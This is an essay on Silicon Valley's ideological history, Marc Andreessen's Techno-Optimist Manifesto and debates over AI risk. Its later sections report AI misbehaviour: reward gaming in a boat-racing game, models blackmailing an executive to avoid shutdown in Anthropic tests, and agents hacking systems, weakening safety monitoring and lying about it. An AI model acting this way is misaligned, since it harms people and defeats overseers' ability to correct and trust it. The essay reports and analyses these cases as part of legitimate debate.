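In the 2010s the public became more suspicious of the tech industry. Turner dates the change to 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much the US government was learning from people's internet use. Nadia Asparouhova's *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (American Affairs, 2025) begins with that year's protests against the private buses that took Google's staff to work, then turns to the 2016 election and the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. In *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley* (2026), Weber puts more weight on the companies' growing power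 and on social media that rewarded conflict.

Asparouhova compares the builders with Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller, who turned to large-scale philanthropy when the public was attacking their companies. In her account, criticism forced technologists to ask for the first time why they deserved their position. Some answered that progress was valuable in itself and that too few people were defending it.

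In The Atlantic in July 2019, Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen proposed a new field, "progress studies", to find out why some places and periods, such as Renaissance Florence and industrial northern England, had advanced so much faster than others. They compared it to medicine because it would try to speed up progress as well as understand it. Some historians and economists answered that they had been studying the question for decades. The new field's practical work has been more original. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has helped the National Science Foundation test new ways of funding research, and it campaigns for faster environmental reviews and drug trials.

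Marc Andreessen published "It's Time to Build" in April 2020, when American hospitals were short of masks and ventilators. He argued that the country had the money and the knowledge to make them but had lost the will, and that established companies were using regulation to keep out competitors. He made the same complaint about housing, universities and factories. He asked the right to stop protecting old companies and the left to prove that government could build better schools, hospitals and transport. Two years later, Katherine Boyle's appeal to "the builder class" had much the same targets.

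In the 1990s, Wired's writers mostly wanted the government to leave them alone, whereas in 2020 Andreessen complained that the government could not get anything done. A lack of willpower only partly explains this, because voters often use legal means to block new housing. The journalist Ezra Klein replied to Andreessen within days that American institutions let too many people veto projects. He and Derek Thompson later developed the point in their book *Abundance*.

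### The canon

Most of these stages are represented in the reading list that Collison sent to Tanner Greer. Besides the works by Graham and Thiel, it includes the Whole Earth Catalog, Gordon's history of American growth, Cowen's blog and *The Sovereign Individual*. On Scholar's Stage, Greer sorts most of the titles into science fiction, histories of ambitious men and inventions, books on science and mathematics, startup advice and histories of startups. He thinks people read the biographies much as the Greeks and Romans read Plutarch, to find conduct worth imitating.

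Farrell thinks a reader who finds Elon Musk on the same list as Theodore Roosevelt may conclude that entrepreneurs make history and regulators get in the way. The list also includes James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which many technologists read as an attack on government planning. Scott more broadly criticized anyone who simplifies a complicated society to make it fit a plan, and Farrell thinks this describes Musk's attempt in 2025 to remake the federal government.

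The reading list shows which arguments an ambitious newcomer is expected to recognize. It is limited evidence of belief, because Collison was not recommending the books and Greer doubts that the average founder has read them all.

### Has the old ideology survived?

Asparouhova thinks that Barbrook and Cameron's "Californian Ideology" no longer describes Silicon Valley, if it ever did. In her view, technologists prize individual talent because it benefits everyone, which makes them closer to collectivists than to libertarians. She contrasts the libertarian Cato Institute, which describes its goal as a free society, with the Institute for Progress, which wants faster scientific and industrial progress and supports deregulation only as a means to it.

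She argues that the backlash broke a fairly uniform industry into rival movements, and she lists seven.

| Movement | What its members want |
|---|---|
| Progress | To understand and speed up scientific and economic progress |
| Abundance | More housing, energy and infrastructure, with attention to who benefits |
| New Right | Strong leadership that protects families and local communities |
| American dynamism | New infrastructure, factories and defense companies that serve the nation |
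| Effective altruism | Giving based on rationalist and utilitarian reasoning |
| Tech ethics | Less algorithmic bias and misinformation |
| Network state | New countries that begin as online communities |

These movements disagree about human nature, whether to preserve or reinvent society, and whether government basically works. Effective altruists and tech ethicists are the most willing to cooperate with government, while the New Right and the abundance movement want to reform it. Still, Asparouhova believes Silicon Valley is developing a "class consciousness", a sense of being different from other elites. She calls the new outlook Hamiltonian, after Alexander Hamilton's belief in a strong national government. Companies that build rockets, factories and power plants need political allies in a way that software companies did not.

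Nathan Schneider disagrees, arguing in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (2025) that the ideology merely retreated during Trump's first term, when employees were forcing companies to give up military and immigration contracts. He quotes Andreessen as saying that "The Californian ideology was real and correct". Schneider sees its core as the habit of letting new products replace political decisions, as when a city relies on ride-hailing apps instead of building good public transit. Weber remembers a tolerant, hopeful culture in the 1990s, which he believes is giving way to nationalism and military contracts. He regards "builders" as a word invented to flatter the heads of startups.

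Asparouhova is persuasive about the variety of opinion, and the 2017 survey supports her on libertarianism. Her evidence for a class consciousness is much weaker. The phrase came from someone at a small seminar that she helped organize, and she writes as a member of the group she describes. The wish for a capable state is also not entirely new. Barbrook and Cameron already described companies that depended on defense contracts while praising free markets, so part of the change is that builders now ask for government help openly.

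Her account is also compatible with much of Schneider's. A founder can want the government to buy his drones and approve his power plant within months, and still think it should not decide which AI models he may release. This opposition to needing permission in advance has lasted from Wired to Andreessen, and it is the part of the inherited outlook that matters most in the argument about AI.

### A family quarrel

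The AI safety movement has some of the same origins. In the late 1980s the philosopher Max More and a few friends in California started a magazine called Extropy, and an email list soon followed. The extropians hoped that technology would end aging, increase intelligence and eventually let people leave their biological bodies behind. They also believed in "spontaneous order", the idea that markets and other systems can organize themselves without central direction. Barbrook and Cameron twice attacked this "Extropian cult" and accused its members of expecting social privilege to bring immortality.

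Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson took part in the extropians' email discussions. At the time, Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded his institute to build it. He changed his mind after concluding that a more intelligent machine would not automatically care about people. In 2006 Hanson, a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason University, started Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky became its other main writer. Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and helped launch its annual conference, where he met DeepMind's founders before investing in their company. More recently, the effective accelerationist Guillaume Verdon named his company Extropic.

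Wiener is another influence shared by both sides of the debate. The communes took from him a comforting picture of a connected world, but in 1960 he also warned that people might be unable to stop a machine once it was pursuing a purpose they had not really intended. AI safety researchers still quote that warning.

Much of the quarrel over AI is between people who agree about a great deal. Both sides tend to believe that intelligence is the most powerful force in history, that machines can surpass human beings, and that a few gifted people can change the outcome. They disagree about whether competition and trial and error would correct a serious mistake in time. Other critics of the industry, such as labor unions and most tech ethicists, owe little to the extropians, and Barbrook and Cameron regarded the "supposed advances" of AI as a fantasy. But Hanson and Yudkowsky held one of the first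 long public debates about a runaway AI in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Hanson expected gradual change spread across many competing projects, while Yudkowsky feared that a single system could improve itself and overtake everyone.

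## What does the Techno-Optimist Manifesto argue, and does it hold up?

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen posted on his firm's website in October 2023, is the best-known statement of the builders' side of the debate. He argues that technology is the source of nearly everything good in human life, and that slowing AI would therefore kill people. Economic history supports much of what he says about growth. His conclusion about AI is much weaker, because he counts the people who would die during a delay but not the people a delay might save.

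### The argument

The manifesto is about 5,000 words long and consists mostly of short declarations that begin "We believe". It has no footnotes and ends instead with a list of "patron saints" whose work Andreessen wants people to read. They range from Adam Smith to @BasedBeffJezos, the account Guillaume Verdon used to promote effective accelerationism. The main argument has five steps.

1. Growth underlies everything good. A society that stops growing starts to fight over what it already has, and eventually it collapses.
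2. Technology is the only lasting source of growth. A larger population and more natural resources also help, but rich countries are losing people and resources have limits.
3. Free markets direct technology best. Prices carry information that no central planner could collect, and sellers who ignore their customers go out of business.
4. Intelligence speeds up both technology and growth, and AI will vastly increase the supply of intelligence.
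5. Any slowing of AI therefore costs lives, and preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder".

He then names his enemies, which he says are bad ideas rather than bad people. Some are familiar targets of the builders, such as bureaucracy, central planning and regulatory capture. Others are terms he thinks have been used in a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He believes people who hold these ideas suffer from resentment and need help escaping it.

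Pethokoukis (2023), in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, found nothing in the manifesto to disagree with. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of its statements, but objected to its accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) criticized its list of enemies, which includes risk management and appeared while a court was hearing how the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had ignored it. The comparison is a little unfair, since FTX's founder was on trial for fraud, which Andreessen does not defend. But risk management is a strange thing to list as an enemy, because any company that holds other people's money needs it.

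Andreessen calls techno-optimism a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says he is not a utopian. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected both claims. Meyer is clearly right that the philosophy is political. Andreessen wants markets to run the economy and opposes a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals". He accepts a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, but doesn't mention higher taxes on the rich, which most founders supported in the 2017 survey.

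### Growth and technology

Growth deserves much of the credit that Andreessen gives it. For most of history nearly everyone was poor, and countries that became rich fed and educated their people better and lost far fewer of their children. But he overstates the case when he credits growth with "everything good". Costa Ricans live about as long as Americans on a fraction of the income, partly because their government built a good system of basic health care. Andreessen also quotes the economist Paul Collier's more careful claim that growth does not cure everything but a lack of it is deadly. Neither claim justifies risking extinction, which would end growth permanently.

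Most economists also agree that technology drives growth in the long run. A factory that keeps adding identical machines gets less from each new one, so output per person can keep rising only if the machines or the methods improve. In 1957 Robert Solow estimated that extra capital explained only about an eighth of the growth in American output per hour since 1909. The rest included better schooling and management as well as new inventions. Andreessen leaves schooling and management out of his list of sources of growth, along with the laws and institutions that make people willing to invest.

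He goes further and claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology caused. As evidence, he lists past successes such as the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution, electric light and vaccines. But he chose problems that inventors had already solved, so the list cannot show that they will solve the rest. He also says that the internet solved isolation, but many people who use it are still lonely.

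Andreessen's energy goal shows how loosely he treats physical limits. He wants to raise everyone's energy consumption to the American level and then multiply it by 1,000, a goal that Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* mocks. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each, so 8 billion people using 1,000 times as much would need about 72,000 terawatts, more than half the power that Earth absorbs from the sun. If nuclear plants supplied it, as he proposes, nearly all of it would end up as extra heat and make the planet uninhabitable. He also hopes that people will settle other planets, which would spread the heat around.

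### Who gets the benefits?

Andreessen argues that markets share the benefits of technology widely. He writes that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The figure comes from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that Nordhaus estimated the share at 2.2% for American businesses outside farming over the whole postwar period.

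Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, measured the profits firms make by keeping some of the returns from their innovations. Suppose a new process cuts the cost of making a product from $10 to $9. A company with no competitors could still charge $10 and keep the whole dollar. If competition forces the price down to $9.07, the company keeps seven cents and its customers get the other 93. Nordhaus estimated that innovators start with about 7% of the value, and that this extra profit shrinks by about a fifth each year as rivals copy them. The seven cents becomes 5.6 cents in the second year and less than one cent by the tenth. The average over the life of the innovation, with later years counting for less, is 2.2%.

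Nordhaus was trying to explain the stock market boom of the late 1990s, when the value of "new economy" companies rose by about $6 trillion. He calculated that the rise would make sense if these companies could keep 90% of the value they created, but the historical record suggested that they would keep very little, so the 2% figure was originally bad news for technology investors. They were making the same mistake as an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold and expects to sell it at today's price, even though gold would soon be cheap.

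The 2% figure is an average for a whole economy, so it is a poor guide to how much any one company keeps. Peter Thiel's advice to aim for monopoly makes sense because a monopolist keeps a larger share of the value it creates. Frontier labs might keep far more than 2% if a few of them come to control the best AI, or less if cheap copies appear quickly.

The figure also measures benefits to buyers and sellers and leaves out harm to everyone else. The companies that added lead to gasoline probably captured a small share of its value to drivers, but the public breathed the lead. The figure doesn't show how the other 98% is divided, either. A new machine can make a product cheaper for millions of people and still leave the workers it replaces worse off.

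Andreessen treats the 2% as an argument for free markets, but it is also a standard argument for government support of research. A company that expects to keep 2% of the benefits will ignore many projects that would be worthwhile for society. Andreessen partly accepts this, since he lists basic research among the things that market wealth pays for. His other examples of progress also relied heavily on public money and rules, as the early internet did. Governments and charitable foundations paid for much of the Green Revolution, and regulators require companies to test vaccines before selling them.

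By the same reasoning, the owners of an AI company would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, so the market will not make them spend as much on safety as everyone else would want.

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Andreessen says that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The economist David Ricardo used this idea in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 contracts or 100 lesson plans in an hour, while a person can write one contract or five lesson plans. The system is better at both, but it gives up one contract for every lesson plan it writes. The person gives up only a fifth of a contract, so both sides gain if the person sticks to lesson plans.

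So the person always has something to sell, but it may not be worth much, because her wage depends on AI remaining scarce and expensive. If an hour of the AI system's time costs $10, the system can produce a lesson plan for 10 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than that, so at five plans an hour she earns 50 cents an hour. If the system's time costs $1,000 an hour, a lesson plan costs $10 and she can earn $50 an hour.

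Noah Smith has defended the optimistic view by arguing that computing power may stay scarce, because people will keep finding more valuable uses for it. Andreessen cannot easily use this defense, since he wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". Horses also kept a comparative advantage in some farm work after tractors arrived, but the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

His second argument is that markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, the value that one more worker adds. Technology raises productivity, he writes, and therefore "drives wages up, not down". This confuses marginal productivity with output per worker. If robots let 10 people in a warehouse do the work of 100, output per worker rises tenfold, but an eleventh person might add nothing. He is right that wages have risen enormously over the past 300 years, but this was mostly because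 new tasks appeared that machines could not do. British wages still lagged behind output for decades early in the Industrial Revolution. AI might also learn the new tasks as quickly as people do, which no earlier machine could.

Andreessen still holds this view. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI extends people's thinking more than it replaces them. Total employment is a poor test of that claim, because people who lose good jobs often take worse ones. Pay and hiring in the occupations where AI is most capable are better tests, particularly for beginners, whose tasks are usually the easiest to automate. If beginners' prospects worsened while the economy kept adding jobs, Andreessen could still be right about employment, but he would be wrong to promise that technology raises everyone's wages.

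### The precautionary principle

Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". Governments adopted a mild version of it at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection. Some environmental groups prefer a strict version, which would forbid a new activity until its supporters showed it was safe.

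He claims the principle would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire. This is plausible for the strict version, because nobody could have shown that fire was safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strict version defeats itself, since a ban can also be dangerous and would have to pass the same test. But the Rio version asks only for cost-effective measures, and governments have to weigh costs against benefits to find them. A rule that made AI companies test for dangerous abilities could easily satisfy the Rio version.

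Nuclear power is Andreessen's best example. He says that people invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power, although historians usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s. He is right that caution about nuclear power had victims. Countries that gave it up or never built it burned more coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. These deaths attract less attention than a reactor accident because nobody can say which patients with lung disease would otherwise have lived.

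American utilities stopped ordering reactors partly because of regulation, but also because construction costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. France built most of its reactors in about 15 years, using a state-owned company and government safety checks. This supports Andreessen's belief that a country can build quickly, but not his belief that free markets are the best way to do it.

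### What would a year's delay cost?

The manifesto's use of the word "murder" reflects a serious point, that delay can kill people just as haste can. To compare the two using invented numbers, suppose advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year once new treatments had spread widely. A one-year delay would then mean 5 million more deaths. The stage of wide use is the right one to count from because a late start pushes back every later stage too.

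Now suppose the delay also makes human extinction slightly less likely. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. The delay breaks even when

reduction in risk = (lives saved per year × years of delay) ÷ people alive.

Five million divided by 8 billion is 0.000625, or 0.0625 percentage points. If the risk started at 5%, the delay would have to lower it to 4.9375%.

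| Length of delay | Lives AI would save each year | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5 million | 0.031 percentage points |
| One year | 5 million | 0.0625 percentage points |
| Ten years | 5 million | 0.625 percentage points |
| One year | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

The last row assumes that AI would prevent all of the world's deaths, about 60 million a year. Even then, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than three quarters of a percentage point. To conclude that any slowing of AI is wrong, Andreessen has to believe that delay would barely reduce the risk.

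The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Andreessen blocked on Twitter, had already criticized him on this point in June 2023. Patel was replying to Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which described huge benefits from AI and denied that it could ever turn on people. Patel answered that a technology powerful enough to produce such benefits could also do great harm, even if neither it nor its makers were malicious. The people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant, he noted, did not want it to melt down. Some of Patel's readers objected that Andreessen had promised only tools that would make people smarter, not machines more capable than people. That objection became harder to sustain in October, when the manifesto predicted an "intelligence takeoff" and called AI a "universal problem solver".

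The calculation does not show that delay is a good idea, because a 10% chance of extinction might still be 10% a year later. The extra time helps only if people use it, for instance to find better ways of controlling AI systems or to agree on rules. If there is a one-in-ten chance that they will use the year well, the delay is worthwhile only if using it well would reduce the risk by at least 0.625 percentage points.

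If the most careful company stops, its rivals may continue. The world would then get advanced AI at about the same time from people who take less care, and the risk could rise. But the delay would also cause fewer deaths, because patients could get the new drugs from a competitor. A delay that applied to every company in every country would cause more deaths and might prevent more danger, but it would be much harder to negotiate and enforce.

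The break-even point is much lower if future people count. Suppose 792 billion more people will live if humanity survives. Adding them to the 8 billion alive today cuts the break-even reduction to 0.000625 percentage points, a hundredth of the original figure. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this way of counting, lowering the risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Many philosophers disagree, arguing that people who never exist are not deprived of anything. Andreessen can't easily make that objection, since he wants the population to grow to 50 billion and beyond.

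Some of Andreessen's later remarks suggest that a short delay would cause fewer deaths than the manifesto implies. In the a16z podcast episode *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he says that change will come more slowly than either utopians or "doomers" expect, because a world of 8 billion people is messy. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he says that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and a lack of infrastructure. If hospitals and drug regulators take years to adopt what AI makes possible, holding back the most powerful new model for three months may make little difference to patients. Governments could also restrict the most dangerous systems and still let researchers use existing ones to look for medicines.

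Even if a delay led to deaths, it would not be murder in the ordinary sense, which requires an intention to kill. A legislator who votes for safety tests may expect some patients to die waiting, but she does not want them to. If failing to save people were murder, an investor who bought a yacht instead of donating mosquito nets would be guilty too. Effective altruists have long made a milder version of this argument, that rich people should give money to save lives.

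### A more modest optimism

The best defense of the manifesto is that it challenges a real bias. Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist* observes that people are excited by each new phone but gloomy about "technology" in general. Harm from a new product makes news, but few people notice the harm that technology has prevented, such as deaths from smallpox. Andreessen Horowitz still presents the manifesto as an answer to this pessimism. On January 1, 2026, it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation between the firm's founders about the manifesto.

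The philosopher John Danaher worked out a more careful version of the outlook a year before the manifesto. *Techno-Optimism* defines a techno-optimist as someone who holds that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. To defend this view, a person must establish certain facts about the world and choose values by which to judge them, then show that the good does prevail by those values, or will, and that technology is an important part of the reason.

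Andreessen gives many facts about growth but little support for the other parts of his argument. He mostly measures success by falling prices and rising abundance. Someone who cares more about equality or wild nature could accept all his economic history and still reach a different conclusion. Danaher also discusses the objections that progress may be unsustainable and that technology alone is not enough. Both apply to the manifesto, which depends on endless expansion and contains little about the public institutions that helped bring earlier inventions to everyone.

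Königs, another philosopher, rejects Danaher's definition because it requires an optimist to believe that technology makes the world good, while many self-described optimists may believe only that it makes the world better. A doctor in a very poor country might think that life there is still mostly hard but that vaccines have improved it enormously. By Danaher's definition, she might not count as an optimist. Either way, her opinion of vaccines would not commit her to any opinion about a new and more dangerous technology.

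Danaher concludes that the strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible because they require knowledge of the future that nobody has. He thinks a modest form may be defensible. If a good future is possible and human effort can make it more likely, optimism may be reasonable because it encourages that effort. For example, a pessimist who saw no chance of curing a disease would never start the research.

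Andreessen comes close to this position when he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that people have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and they are responsible for it. Elsewhere he describes markets and technology as a machine that "spirals continuously upward", which leaves people much less to be responsible for. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, also calls himself a techno-optimist. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he argues that optimism means working for a good future, not just declaring one inevitable. A researcher who spends a year looking for ways to control a dangerous AI system would be an optimist by that standard, even if her work delayed its release.

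## How do techno-optimists answer the claim that AI could be catastrophic?

Techno-optimists mostly answer that the fear is irrational and that losing to China would be worse. Marc Andreessen made this case most fully in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay that his venture firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He is right that people have often panicked over harmless inventions and that rules for AI could turn into censorship. But later evidence goes against his central claim, that AI cannot turn on people because it has no goals. By 2026, AI agents were breaking into computer systems without permission.

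Andreessen said he wrote "Why AI Will Save the World" because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels (Shin, 2023). In the essay, he rejects the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or make inequality much worse. He largely repeated his argument about jobs in the manifesto four months later.

He accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. His remedy is to enforce existing laws, which already forbid hacking and making bioweapons, and to use AI for defense. This remedy works best where defenders can act quickly, as when a company fixes a software flaw within hours. It works less well against a new virus, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. The threat of prison also does not deter an attacker who expects to die.

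### A history of false alarms

Andreessen writes that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a contagious fear that it will ruin society. He cites Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper stories about such fears. At least one similar scare has involved AI. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's chatbots, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

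Past false alarms are weaker evidence against a rare disaster than they seem. If each major technology had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that 20 in a row would cause none is about 36% (0.95^20). A clean record over 20 technologies is therefore compatible with a 5% risk from the next one, and it would take about 60 to make a risk that high look unlikely. The record also cannot include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

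A collection of silly scares also leaves out the warnings that proved right. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. Other alarms look false only because people acted on them. In 1974 scientists warned that chemicals in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and governments prevented the worst of the damage by agreeing in 1987 to phase the chemicals out.

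Andreessen himself complained in "It's Time to Build" that Western institutions were unprepared for the coronavirus despite many warnings. Some of those warnings had looked like false alarms because the 2009 swine flu was milder than experts had feared. He now thinks the missing masks and gowns would probably have done little good, as he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, but that does not make the warnings about a pandemic wrong.

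Past panics are good evidence against a new fear when it repeats an old one. Critics once said that novels, radio and television would rot young minds, so anyone who says the same of chatbots needs more than alarm to support the claim. Forecasters who have repeatedly predicted disaster and been wrong also deserve less trust. But past panics are a poor guide when the feared harm depends on abilities that earlier inventions lacked, such as copying themselves to new places or looking for ways around security measures.

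Andreessen concedes that a panic does not prove the concern is baseless. His more modest complaint is that hysteria makes serious problems harder to confront. Others made this complaint in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) called anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation "absurd and irresponsible". *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) accepted that AI has many real risks but argued that a constant focus on the end of the world had made things worse. Both views are compatible with support for strict safety rules.

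### Can a machine that isn't alive have goals?

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He says AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long made a more careful version of this argument. He says that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that it does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, people have that desire because their ancestors competed with one another, and engineers don't need to build it into a machine. Pinker (2026) distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

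Most safety researchers agree that intelligence does not create a lust for power. They worry about what a capable system will do to achieve the objectives people give it, and a system can pursue an objective without being alive. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that it estimates how likely each available move is to lead to a win and plays the best one. It feels nothing about winning, but it will still take an opponent's queen and get around most defenses.

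AI agents acquire their objectives less directly. A company first trains a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Next, it gives the model tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. It then connects the model to tools such as a web browser and runs it in a loop. The model takes an action, receives the result, and chooses another action until the task is complete.

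The score used to train an AI system may not capture what the company wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. The computer scientist Stuart Russell adds that almost any objective gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is switched off.

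In 2025 Anthropic tested leading models from several companies by putting them in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the messages revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Under one set of conditions, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Fortune (2025) reported that in a harsher scenario, most of the models were willing to take actions that led to the executive's death. Anthropic called the harsher setup "extremely contrived".

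*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returned to this behavior a year later. According to The Next Web (2026), the Anthropic researchers thought the behavior came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. In The Next Web's less dramatic interpretation, the model had been trained on many stories about cornered machines and, when placed in a similar scene, produced what usually comes next.

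Andreessen welcomed this explanation. According to a summary of *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI*, a May 2026 podcast episode, he said that "doomers" had written the scenarios and the model had acted them out. He advised companies not to build a killer AI and not to train it on text that tells it to be one. But in accepting this explanation, he concedes most of what he denied in 2023. A program that isn't alive learned to threaten someone to avoid a shutdown, although its makers never intended it to, and the threat is no less dangerous if the program learned it from fiction.

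The explanation for the blackmail is also uncertain. Silicon Canals corrected its own story in October 2026 because it had presented the researchers' preferred hypothesis as a proven cause. Later Claude models rarely or never blackmailed anyone in the test, but some may have been trained on text about it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures in models acting as agents, including sabotaging code, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower has little to do with self-preservation, so stories about machines under threat are unlikely to explain all of these failures.

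### The agent incidents of 2026

Those experiments used invented companies, but in 2026 agents also misbehaved in the real world. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that models had hacked outside websites during internal cybersecurity tests, according to *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

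On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of "concerning" AI behavior (ABC News, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, 2026). They were its first reports under a new disclosure framework, and in one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). The company also introduced a process for employees to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Sam Altman then said OpenAI would disclose more incidents, but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, 2026).

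OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in mid-October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By then OpenAI had published 19 cases. A few days later it described two more in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents had falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that month that OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

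Sam reads such incidents as signs either that the companies have careless security or that their models are slipping out of their control. Both may be true, because a capable agent is most likely to escape control where security is careless. Either way, the incidents refute Andreessen's assurance that people control AI "like any other technology", because other technologies do not turn off safeguards in order to finish a task.

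The incidents do not show that any agent wanted power or had a lasting plan of its own. Most are consistent with an agent that pushed too hard to complete its task. They also can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the 19 cases could come from thousands of runs or billions. The delays in discovery are more worrying, because a company cannot correct behavior it has not noticed.

### What would count as evidence?

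Andreessen asks what hypothesis the people who fear AI are testing, what would prove them wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was near. His criticism applies to some of them. If they take a model's bad behavior as evidence that AI is dangerous and its good behavior as evidence that it has learned to hide its intentions, no result could count against their theory. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Because he said only "might", humanity's survival would not disprove his claim.

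Nobody can safely test whether AI would kill everyone, but that fear depends on several narrower claims that evaluators can test.

| Claim | Test | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Systems can carry out long projects alone | Time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the length of task that a system completes half the time | The length stops growing |
| Systems can help amateurs make weapons | Compare beginners who use the system with beginners who use only the internet | Both groups do equally well |
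| Systems break rules to finish their work | Give an agent a task in a mock company and put a rule in its way | Violations stay near zero as systems become more capable |
| Systems behave better when watched | Compare runs in which the system mentions a possible test with runs in which it does not | Behavior is the same in both |

Good test results support only limited conclusions. If an agent breaks no rules in 300 runs, its true rate of violations could be as high as 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the 20 technologies. At a million runs a day, that would mean up to 10,000 violations daily. A system may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Still, the blackmail results changed between generations of models, so researchers were measuring something that could get better or worse. Andreessen's questions were fair in 2023, but they are no longer a reason to dismiss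 the subject.

People can also act on a danger without predicting when it will cause harm. An engineer who finds rusted bolts on a bridge can recommend closing it without naming the day it will fall. In *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht (2026) similarly distinguishes forecasts from diagnoses, although he does so to defend critics of the AI industry and has little sympathy for the safety movement. Andreessen's own forecast is no easier to test. He predicts that AI will bring an unprecedented boom if governments allow it, so he could blame any disappointment on regulation.

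### The comparison with a cult

Andreessen calls the AI risk movement an apocalypse cult. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming event will transform the world and that a devoted group will survive it or bring it about. He also notes that the movement attracted wealthy donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

There is some truth in this criticism. Many rationalists in the Bay Area live and socialize together and work at organizations that share their beliefs, so members who change their minds may lose their friends and their salaries. A few offshoots have been alarming, including a breakaway group called the Zizians, some of whose members have been charged with murder. Outsiders have good reason to check the community's claims and not to treat agreement within it as independent confirmation.

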